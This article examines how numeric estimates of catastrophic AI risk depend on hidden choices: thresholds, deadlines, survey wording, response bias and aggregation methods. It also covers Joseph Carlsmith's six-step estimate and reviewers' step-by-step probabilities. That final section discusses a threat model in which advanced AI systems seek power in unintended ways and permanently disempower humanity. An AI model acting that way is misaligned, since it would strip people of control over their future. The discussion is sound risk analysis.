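# Do numeric estimates of catastrophic AI risk hide their assumptions?

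## What a probability of AI catastrophe says and leaves unsaid

An estimate of catastrophic AI risk gives the probability that artificial intelligence will kill a large share of the world's people, cause human extinction, or bring about a lasting loss of human control over the future. Researchers, forecasters and public officials have offered widely varying estimates, often under the half-joking name "p(doom)". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with a proven record gave a median 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, according to Rose Hadshar's account, written with the organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think extinction is close to guaranteed if anyone builds superintelligent AI; the essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* disputes their book. Lina Khan gave 15% while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission,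 and considered that optimistic.

The Khan anecdote comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that such numbers are disguised guesses, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". Defenders of giving such estimates argue that stating a probability opens a belief to criticism and lets others track who turns out to be right. These defenders include a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024).

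### Degrees of belief

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident by counting how many similar drivers crashed in earlier years. This kind of probability is a frequency. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so a probability for one has to be a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out the traditional way to define credence precisely, which uses betting. A person's credence in an event is 10% if they would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 10 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. This definition is awkward for extinction, because no winner would be left to collect. Some philosophers avoid the problem by asking only what price the person considers fair, whether or not any money changes hands.

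An estimate based on how often similar events have happened depends on which events are counted as similar. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A man's estimated chance of living to 80, for example, depends on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether superintelligent AI will arrive or escape control, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. They grant that AI differs from other events in degree, because no event has a single correct reference class.

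The rules of probability put some limits on estimates of AI catastrophe. Someone who gives a 5% chance to a catastrophe by 2050 and a 3% chance to the same catastrophe by 2100 has made a mistake, since anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. An opponent could sell that person a bet that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens by 2050 for 5 cents, buy the same bet for 2100 from them for 3 cents, and never lose money. But the rules require little beyond this kind of consistency, so one person can put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 90% without either breaking them.

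This freedom helps to explain why estimates differ by factors of a thousand or more. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal compares the task with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who has never looked it up still knows it is between a few hundred and 20 billion, which limits how wrong the guess can be. A guess about the probability of extinction has no such lower limit. In another of titotal's examples, a hypothetical friend who knows nothing about volcanoes thinks 5% is a modest estimate of the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's figure is 700 times too high.

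### Calibration and the event that happens once

The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will occur. The test needs many forecasts, because either outcome of a single event is compatible with a forecast of 1% or of 60%. An AI catastrophe could be one of the rare events that a 1% forecast allows for, and reaching 2100 without one would fit the 40% chance that a 60% forecast leaves. Neither outcome would show that a forecaster was calibrated, and after an extinction nobody could score the forecasts. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would still be some evidence for the lower forecast, since that outcome is about two and a half times as likely at 1% risk as at 60%.

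Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* adds that one set of beliefs can be better calibrated than another even if the other gives a higher probability to every truth and a lower one to every falsehood.

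Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good forecasting record on ordinary questions carries over to extraordinary ones, and they support the doubt with a calculation. It compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The two forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score (two standard ways of grading forecasts against outcomes). Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

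That goes too far, because the enormous figures come from mixing the rare events with common ones. Suppose the cautious rival forecasts two thousand events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. The forecasts imply that twenty will happen, but only about ten will, and luck seldom produces a gap of that size. For AI catastrophe the problem is more basic, because there aren't two thousand settled questions that resemble it.

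### The choices behind a number

Any published figure depends on six choices: the event and its threshold, the deadline, what the forecaster takes as given, which causal steps count, whom the study asked, and how it combined their answers. A reader needs to know all six to understand what the figure means.

Each study sets its own threshold of harm for a catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, an AI catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, while extinction meant a world population below 5,000. For the period to 2100, Hadshar gives the accomplished forecasters' medians as 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction; specialists in AI gave 12% and 3%. Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction because it also includes any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A world in which AI systems hold power permanently and billions of people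 live on in comfort might count as one. Two people who agree about everything that will happen can therefore report different values of p(doom).

The event being forecast may also differ from the one in the headline. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI specialists and accomplished forecasters. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive before 2100. Strictly, the event is that a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, under a definition that requires it to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting that agreement is close to forecasting AGI itself, but not the same. The institute had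 earlier revised its first LEAP report over a similar confusion. According to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*, the report had misdescribed the result of a question framed as a prediction about other people's judgements.

Deadlines change the estimates even more than thresholds do. The tournament's accomplished forecasters put the probability of AI extinction at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so the last figure is 3,800 times the first. A p(doom) given without a date could be anywhere in that range.

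What the forecaster takes as given is harder to see. A conditional probability is the chance of one event on the assumption that another has occurred. Suppose that someone thinks AGI 20% likely by 2070, thinks extinction 5% likely if it comes, and sees no AI risk otherwise. That person can truthfully report 5% or 1%. After the tournament the institute asked participants to assume AGI by 2070, and among those who replied, the accomplished forecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI specialists' from 2% to 6%. (The later question did not specify AI as the cause, which may account for some of the rise.)

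Assumptions about human behaviour matter as much. A 10% estimate that already allows for new regulation and a determined effort at prevention implies a more dangerous technology than a 10% estimate that assumes neither. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why the baseline is so hard to define. We can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody acts, but AI wouldn't exist without human action. Excluding only the safety work means imagining that companies make their products more capable without making them more controllable, even though customers pay for both.

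A single probability also leaves out the causal steps that lead to catastrophe. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, will kill or disempower everyone, and about an 8% chance that people will use AI to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The same person might have given either number in a survey that asked only about "AI risk". Some forecasters write the steps out and multiply their probabilities, which is called decomposition. This makes the reasoning visible, but errors compound. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by counting six stages and allowing 50% for each. The blogger titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring correlation, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages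 had better than even odds in the later ones.

Studies of this subject mostly survey superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists who were accurate in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that used it for roughly the top 2% of participants. Most who reached that group stayed in it, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* says those tournaments dealt with geopolitics. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call the two groups generalists and specialists.

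Neither forecasting skill nor domain expertise settles who is right about AI. Hadshar finds limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects or distant dates. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that domain experts' estimates are too high, partly because the experts may have entered the field because they already believed AI would change the world.

### Combining five answers

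The method used to combine many people's estimates into one figure can change the result more than arguments about AI do. Suppose five forecasters give 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.2%, the median (the middle estimate) is 1%, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together) is about 0.55%. Depending on the method, the same five estimates could be reported as about one in eight or about one in 180.

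These summaries respond to different people. In the table, one forecaster at a time changes their mind.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 1% | 0.55% |
| The lowest answer falls from 0.001% to 0.0000001% | 12.2% | 1% | 0.09% |
| The highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 0.62% |

The most worried person's answer accounts for ten of the mean's 12.2 percentage points, and differences among the lowest answers barely affect the mean. A single very small answer can greatly lower the geometric mean, and a single zero makes it zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Some forecasters prefer to average odds instead of probabilities (a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9), and the geometric mean of the odds here corresponds to a probability of about 0.64%.

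The best method depends on why the five disagree. The online forum LessWrong's essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary mean for the case where one source is roughly right, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which is which. It also shows that averaging odds geometrically can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For example, three experts might consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, and each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The method then assigns 32.5% to every outcome, for a total of 97.5%.

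A commenter there replies with the example of a lottery ticket. Nine people put its chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, so the mean is about 1 in 100 and the ticket looks like a bargain. In other cases, no kind of average gives the right answer. If two experts both start at 50%, collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%, their combined evidence warrants 10%, which is lower than either estimate. A reader cannot tell from the five forecasters' numbers alone which of these situations applies.

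### What an interval can mean

A range beside an estimate may express one person's uncertainty, which is easiest to see with dates. Assuming the LEAP panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, its experts' median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. When an event either happens or doesn't, its probability already expresses the person's uncertainty, so a range around it must mean something more. It could show a reluctance to bet. For example, a person might bet on the event at 1 cent in the dollar and against it at 10 cents, but refuse both bets at any price in between.

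A range may instead describe how much people's estimates differ. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and the other half gave figures outside that range. The range would be just as wide if every expert were completely sure of their own figure.

Or the range may be the sampling error of a group average, meaning how far the mean or median might have moved if the study had recruited other people of the same sort. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), a reader remarked that the tournament's 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk looked narrow, with upper bounds only two to five times the lower ones. Another explained that the intervals were for each group's median and did not reflect any forecaster's own uncertainty. Such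 intervals shrink by roughly half each time the sample quadruples, however little the people in it know. If five thousand respondents split evenly among the five answers above, the 95% interval for their median would run from 1% to 1%, even though a thousand of them had said 0.001% and another thousand had said 50%.

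## Surveys of AI researchers and the public: how wording changes the answer

Answers in real surveys vary nearly as widely as those in that invented example. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, polled machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 poll, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Its most general question about disaster was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at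 10%*.

About one respondent in twenty answered 70% or more, and those answers account for at least 3.5 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points. At least one in twenty answered 0%, which would make a geometric mean zero. Sampling error is small by comparison, because with this spread and this many respondents, the 95% interval for the mean extends only about 1.2 points to either side. The answers date from October 2023, more than three years ago.

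### Three versions of the question

AI Impacts knew from its earlier polls that wording affects answers, so it gave different versions of the question to random subsets of the researchers. Every version was about the same outcome: extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
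| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 10% | 19.4% |

The loss-of-control version should not have the highest figures, because extinction from a failure to control advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances and so cannot be more probable. No individual researcher made this mistake, since each saw only one version, and two random groups will always differ a little. But AI Impacts got the same two medians, 5% and 10%, in 2022, so chance is not a very convincing explanation. More likely, naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine, and people then judge it more probable.

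Round numbers exaggerate the difference between the medians. Few people answer 7% or 8%, so a group's median tends to jump from 5% to 10% once half its members give 10% or more. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as serious as extinction. The median can be 5% in a group where 49% do so, but it is at least 10% in a group where 51% do. The means, which differ by about three points, better indicate how far opinion moved.

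The 100-year deadline made less difference than one might expect. Perhaps most researchers who fear such an outcome expect it within a century anyway, or they paid little attention to the date, but we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

Anyone citing the poll can choose among these numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", which is almost three times the median for the same question. The description also leaves out disempowerment, so a researcher who expected AI systems to take permanent control without killing anyone appears to have predicted extinction.

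Another change of wording had a far larger effect on the same researchers' forecasts of AI progress. Some estimated when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation seems to be little more than a collection of tasks, so the second milestone should come at about the same time as the first, or earlier. The gap surprised the researchers who ran the poll. Some people defend the distinction because a job may involve more than the tasks one could list, but it is hard to believe that many respondents had worked out a 69-year difference.

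A reader can easily find the wording of each question, the number of answers and how Grace and colleagues combined them, but not the reasoning behind any one answer. The general question doesn't specify which kinds of disempowerment are as severe as extinction, and respondents have to decide how much regulation and safety work to assume. Two researchers might both answer 5%, one because advanced AI seems remote and the other because it seems close but controllable, and those reasons would imply very different things about what to do.

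The poll may also influence estimates that look independent of it. Kauk put the general question, word for word, to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating their training data, including published polls. Someone who asks a chatbot to check the researchers' figure may therefore get back a version of that figure that doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed.

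### Who chooses to answer

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly one in seven replied. Response bias arises when people who reply to a survey differ from those who don't in what it measures. The obvious worry here is that researchers who fear AI were more willing to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes several precautions: the organisers kept the topic vague in the invitation, paid respondents and sent many reminders.

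Grace and colleagues also compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar. In the largest differences, such as those between junior and senior authors or between universities and companies, one group replied at about one and a half times the rate of the other. This suggests that seniority and employer did not badly skew the sample. It is weaker evidence that the respondents' opinions were representative, because nobody knows what the six in seven who did not reply think about extinction.

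To see how much non-response could matter, suppose that 40% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, only 25% of all the researchers invited hold it. If they were three times as likely, the share is 18%. A threefold bias seems implausible for a survey presented as being about progress in AI, and even then a substantial minority would hold the view. But without any assumption about the people who didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere between about 6% and 92%.

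Self-selection can be much stronger when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event began, they answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question. Their median fell in the 40–60% band and their mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the researchers. People who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample, but the surveys also differed in other ways. The organisers added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development and offered bands instead of a blank space, and more than two years of rapid AI progress separated the surveys. It is unclear how much of the tenfold gap between the medians comes from each difference.

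People may also refuse to answer because they dislike the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had declined to take part in the AI Impacts poll, and objected that many of its questions came from an existential-risk perspective. A vague invitation does little to stop such people from dropping out once they see the questions. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. The funding can't have changed what any respondent believed, but a different organisation might have chosen different questions.

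A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential threats are not the main worry for most of them. This need not contradict the AI Impacts poll. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about surveillance or false information, which seem certain to do some harm. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, but when a question names extinction, even those who had never thought about it give a number. It is therefore easy to misread the poll's 5% median as a sign that the typical researcher is alarmed.

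The newest poll measures a policy preference, which can't be converted into a probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Someone might want a slowdown at a 1% risk of extinction because the stakes are so high, or because of a concern unrelated to extinction, while someone else might accept a 10% risk because they expect AI to cure diseases or doubt that a slowdown would hold.

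### Percentages and odds

Wording had a far larger effect when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median for human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample gave their answers as "1 in X". This time the institute first showed them ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

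| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No world event explains a change this large. But the institute altered two things at once, so its result can't show which mattered. The format may explain the change. Most percentages in daily life lie between 1 and 99, and 0.0001% is an odd number to write when guessing. People mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents, where X is large. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may pick whatever looks like a small number in the format provided.

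The other possibility is that the examples were mainly responsible for the tiny answers. Respondents had just read about lightning and future presidents, with odds as low as 1 in 10 million, and their median answer for extinction was slightly lower than that. People who discussed the result online disagreed about which explanation was better, and one of them proposed a test. Some respondents would see rare events expressed as percentages, such as a 0.0003% chance of death by lightning, while others would see common events expressed as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. Tiny answers from the first group would suggest that the examples were responsible, and tiny answers from the second would suggest that the format was.

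Most of the graduates probably had no settled belief this precise, and the survey format helped to produce one, so it would be a mistake to treat 1 in 15 million as a true belief that the percentage question had hidden. Taken literally, the figure means that the typical respondent thinks a given baby is more likely to become president than humanity is to die out this century. The graduates' sense of proportion seems to have been steadier. They rated AI extinction two-fifths as likely as extinction from any cause in the percentage survey and half as likely in the odds survey, even though both estimates were more than half a million times lower in the odds survey. These are ratios of medians, so they need not describe any one person. A survey of the public might therefore be a better guide to which dangers people rank highest than to how probable they think any of them is.

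A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that it probably affected tournament participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views on these risks and superforecasters are used to moving between odds and percentages. Both points are reasonable, but as one reader replied, the discrepancy was almost six orders of magnitude, so even a much smaller effect could be large. If asking for odds had lowered the superforecasters' median for AI extinction a thousandfold, it would have fallen from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. If it had lowered the experts' median ten-thousandfold, that would have fallen from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. Figures that low would support quite different policies from the ones people usually draw from these estimates.

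The researchers in the AI Impacts poll may be more exposed to this effect than the tournament's experts were. They know a lot about machine learning, but many had perhaps never tried to estimate the chance of extinction before. The answers of 0% may reflect this difficulty, since some of those respondents may have meant one in a million and rounded down. Asking a random half of such a sample for odds instead of a percentage would be cheap and would help a great deal in interpreting the well-known 5% figure.

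The staff member said in 2023 that the institute had begun a project on forecasting low probabilities. In late 2025, one of the researchers behind LEAP, the institute's standing panel, wrote that the panel's surveys include tests of wording and of how people enter their answers, and that the results would follow.

### Predicting the panel's vote

LEAP's first report, also from late 2025, mistakenly included a probability that the panellists had not been asked for. The institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The panellists had actually predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress.

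A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a respondent who predicts that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" may be certain of that figure or may only consider it the best guess. Readers can't tell from the answer how confident the respondent is, and they can't tell directly how likely the respondent thinks rapid progress is.

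The blogger titotal, who persuaded the institute to correct the report, calculated what a panellist who thought rapid progress 23% likely should have answered. A footnote in the original report described the question as the probability that panellists would choose each scenario, and titotal used that definition. In titotal's example, the panellist thinks the panel will recognise rapid progress 90% of the time if it happens, and will wrongly report it 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of a correct "rapid" verdict is 23% × 90%, or about 21%. The chance of a mistaken one is 77% × 20%, or about 15%. The panellist should therefore answer 36%, even though they think rapid progress is only 23% likely.

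The question panellists actually saw was about a share of votes, and the best answer to it also depends on the scoring rule. In titotal's example, a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The panel has 57 members, of whom 49 will say progress is rapid if it is, and 13 will say so even if it isn't. The institute scored answers by squared error, so a forecaster does best by giving the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. This is 23% × 49 + 77% × 13, or about 21 people, which is 37% of the panel. (titotal gives 20 people and 35%, slightly less than these inputs produce.) If the institute had scored by absolute error, the best answer would have been the more probable outcome, 13 people or 23%, which matches the panellist's credence only by coincidence.

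Working backwards with the same arithmetic is more troubling for the published figure. Even if a panellist understood the question perfectly, followed the scoring rule and answered 23%, the credence in rapid progress implied by that answer depends on how reliable they expect the panel to be.

| Expected "rapid" votes if progress is rapid | Expected "rapid" votes if it is not | Credence behind an answer of 23% |
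|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 86% (49 of 57) | 23% (13 of 57) | below 1% |

In the bottom row, the panellist expects about 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" even if progress is not rapid, so by answering 23% they almost rule out rapid progress. These cases are only illustrations and leave out the "moderate" option. Few people are likely to have done such a calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and titotal suspects that many panellists simply gave their own probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had. If everyone had made that mistake, the original report would have been right by accident. Presumably only some did, so the 23% is an average of answers to different questions.

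The institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so a direct question could never be scored, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, of the institute, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Rewarding Bob for accurately predicting his colleagues' votes may produce a more useful answer than asking for his own opinion. Karger added that the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence and that the error had no large effect on them.

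titotal accepted much of this, including the point about the report as a whole. Only one of its 18 questions was at issue. But few of the others dealt with AI progress in general, and the institute had cited the 23% figure twice in its post introducing the panel. The example of Bob also has a weakness. If he predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid", he may think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust his colleagues to notice it, or he may think they will vote at random. A single answer can't separate his view of AI from his view of the panel.

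Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the misreported probability, also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a good deal of progress, including household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less had no lower option, and the label may have made the scenario look like a cautious minimum. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers any amount of progress below the slow scenario, and that some respondents had thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This answers the complaint about the missing option, but it also means that panellists started from very different views of what AI could already do, which the three percentages don't show.

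titotal's remedy is to ask panellists directly for the probability of each scenario, and then to ask a separate question that the institute can score. The second question might be which scenario most panellists will choose, or what share of them will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid. A reader could then see what the experts believe about AI and how far they trust one another to recognise it. The cost is a longer survey, and the LEAP researchers already worry that longer surveys make people answer less carefully.

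## Joseph Carlsmith's six-step calculation and the attempts to redo it

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, estimated the probability of one route to existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. On this route, people build AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, and humanity permanently loses control to them. Carlsmith divided the route into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them. Readers could therefore examine his reasoning and redo the calculation, which they can't do when a researcher answers 5% in a survey without giving reasons. His estimate leaves out disasters in which people misuse AI, as well as AI failures that don't involve seeking power.

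Carlsmith calls the systems he has in mind APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power.

| Step | What has to happen by 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
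|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
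| Disempowerment | Almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Every probability after the first is conditional. The 40% for disempowerment, for example, is the chance that humanity loses power if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

Carlsmith gives reasons for most of his numbers. He expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, but leaves a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do those tasks instead. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power in unintended ways under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it meets, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many faults before release. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of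 Hurricane Katrina, and he sees a very big difference between that and the end of human control. Even so, he thinks a world that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

Carlsmith gives much less support for two of the numbers. He bases the 65% for timelines on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy research, but he doesn't set out that forecast. He writes that he hasn't thought very much about the 95% for catastrophe.

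Small changes of opinion compound quickly when the probabilities are multiplied. Raising any one of the first five by ten percentage points gives a result between 5.8% and 6.4%, but raising all five gives 12%, and lowering all five gives 1.8%. Few people could say whether their credence in a step such as alignment difficulty was 40% or 50%, so someone could accept all of Carlsmith's arguments and end up at 2% or 12%.

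In a wider test, Carlsmith put in low and high estimates for the steps and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. These ranges describe how unsteady one person's opinion was. He reported them in a footnote, and the abstract gives no range.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he did not replace the six numbers in the report, which still multiply to about 5%. His replies to Nate Soares in Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* may partly explain the increase. He wrote that he was thinking about revising the disempowerment step, because worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may tend to be the ones where it goes on to take over. But he would have had to raise that step from 40% to 78% to reach 10% by this change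 alone, so he probably changed his mind about other steps too. Readers therefore can't check the assumptions behind his newer estimate the way they can check every assumption behind the 5%.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited others to review the report and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects a dozen of these reviews, by philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and others. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters for probabilities for the same steps, and Carlsmith discussed their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

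| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
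| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
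| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The overall figures are the reviewers' own and don't always equal the product of their steps. Soares's six numbers were quick guesses that he made to compare with a three-step calculation. The table leaves out an anonymous computer scientist who gave no number for alignment difficulty and may have misunderstood the catastrophe step.

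The highest overall figure is nearly four million times the lowest, mainly because of Thorstad, who doubts that AI systems would seek power by default or that they could permanently disempower humanity. His answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment alone would make his total 32,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's.

Eight reviewers gave all six numbers, not counting Thorstad and Soares's quick guesses, and no single step explains most of the differences between their totals. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 20% to 40%, alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for about a quarter of the variation. Timelines account for a fifth and high-impact failures for a sixth. Disagreements about incentives had almost no overall effect, because reviewers who gave low numbers there tended to give high ones on other steps.

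Two people can also agree on the total while disagreeing about nearly every step. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely by 2070 but expects misaligned ones would almost certainly do great damage. The engineer thinks the systems are very likely to arrive by then but expects people to correct their faults in time. If someone built an APS system tomorrow, Wallace's remaining steps would give a risk of about 17%, and the engineer's would give 2.5%. A survey that collected only overall probabilities would have shown no difference between them.

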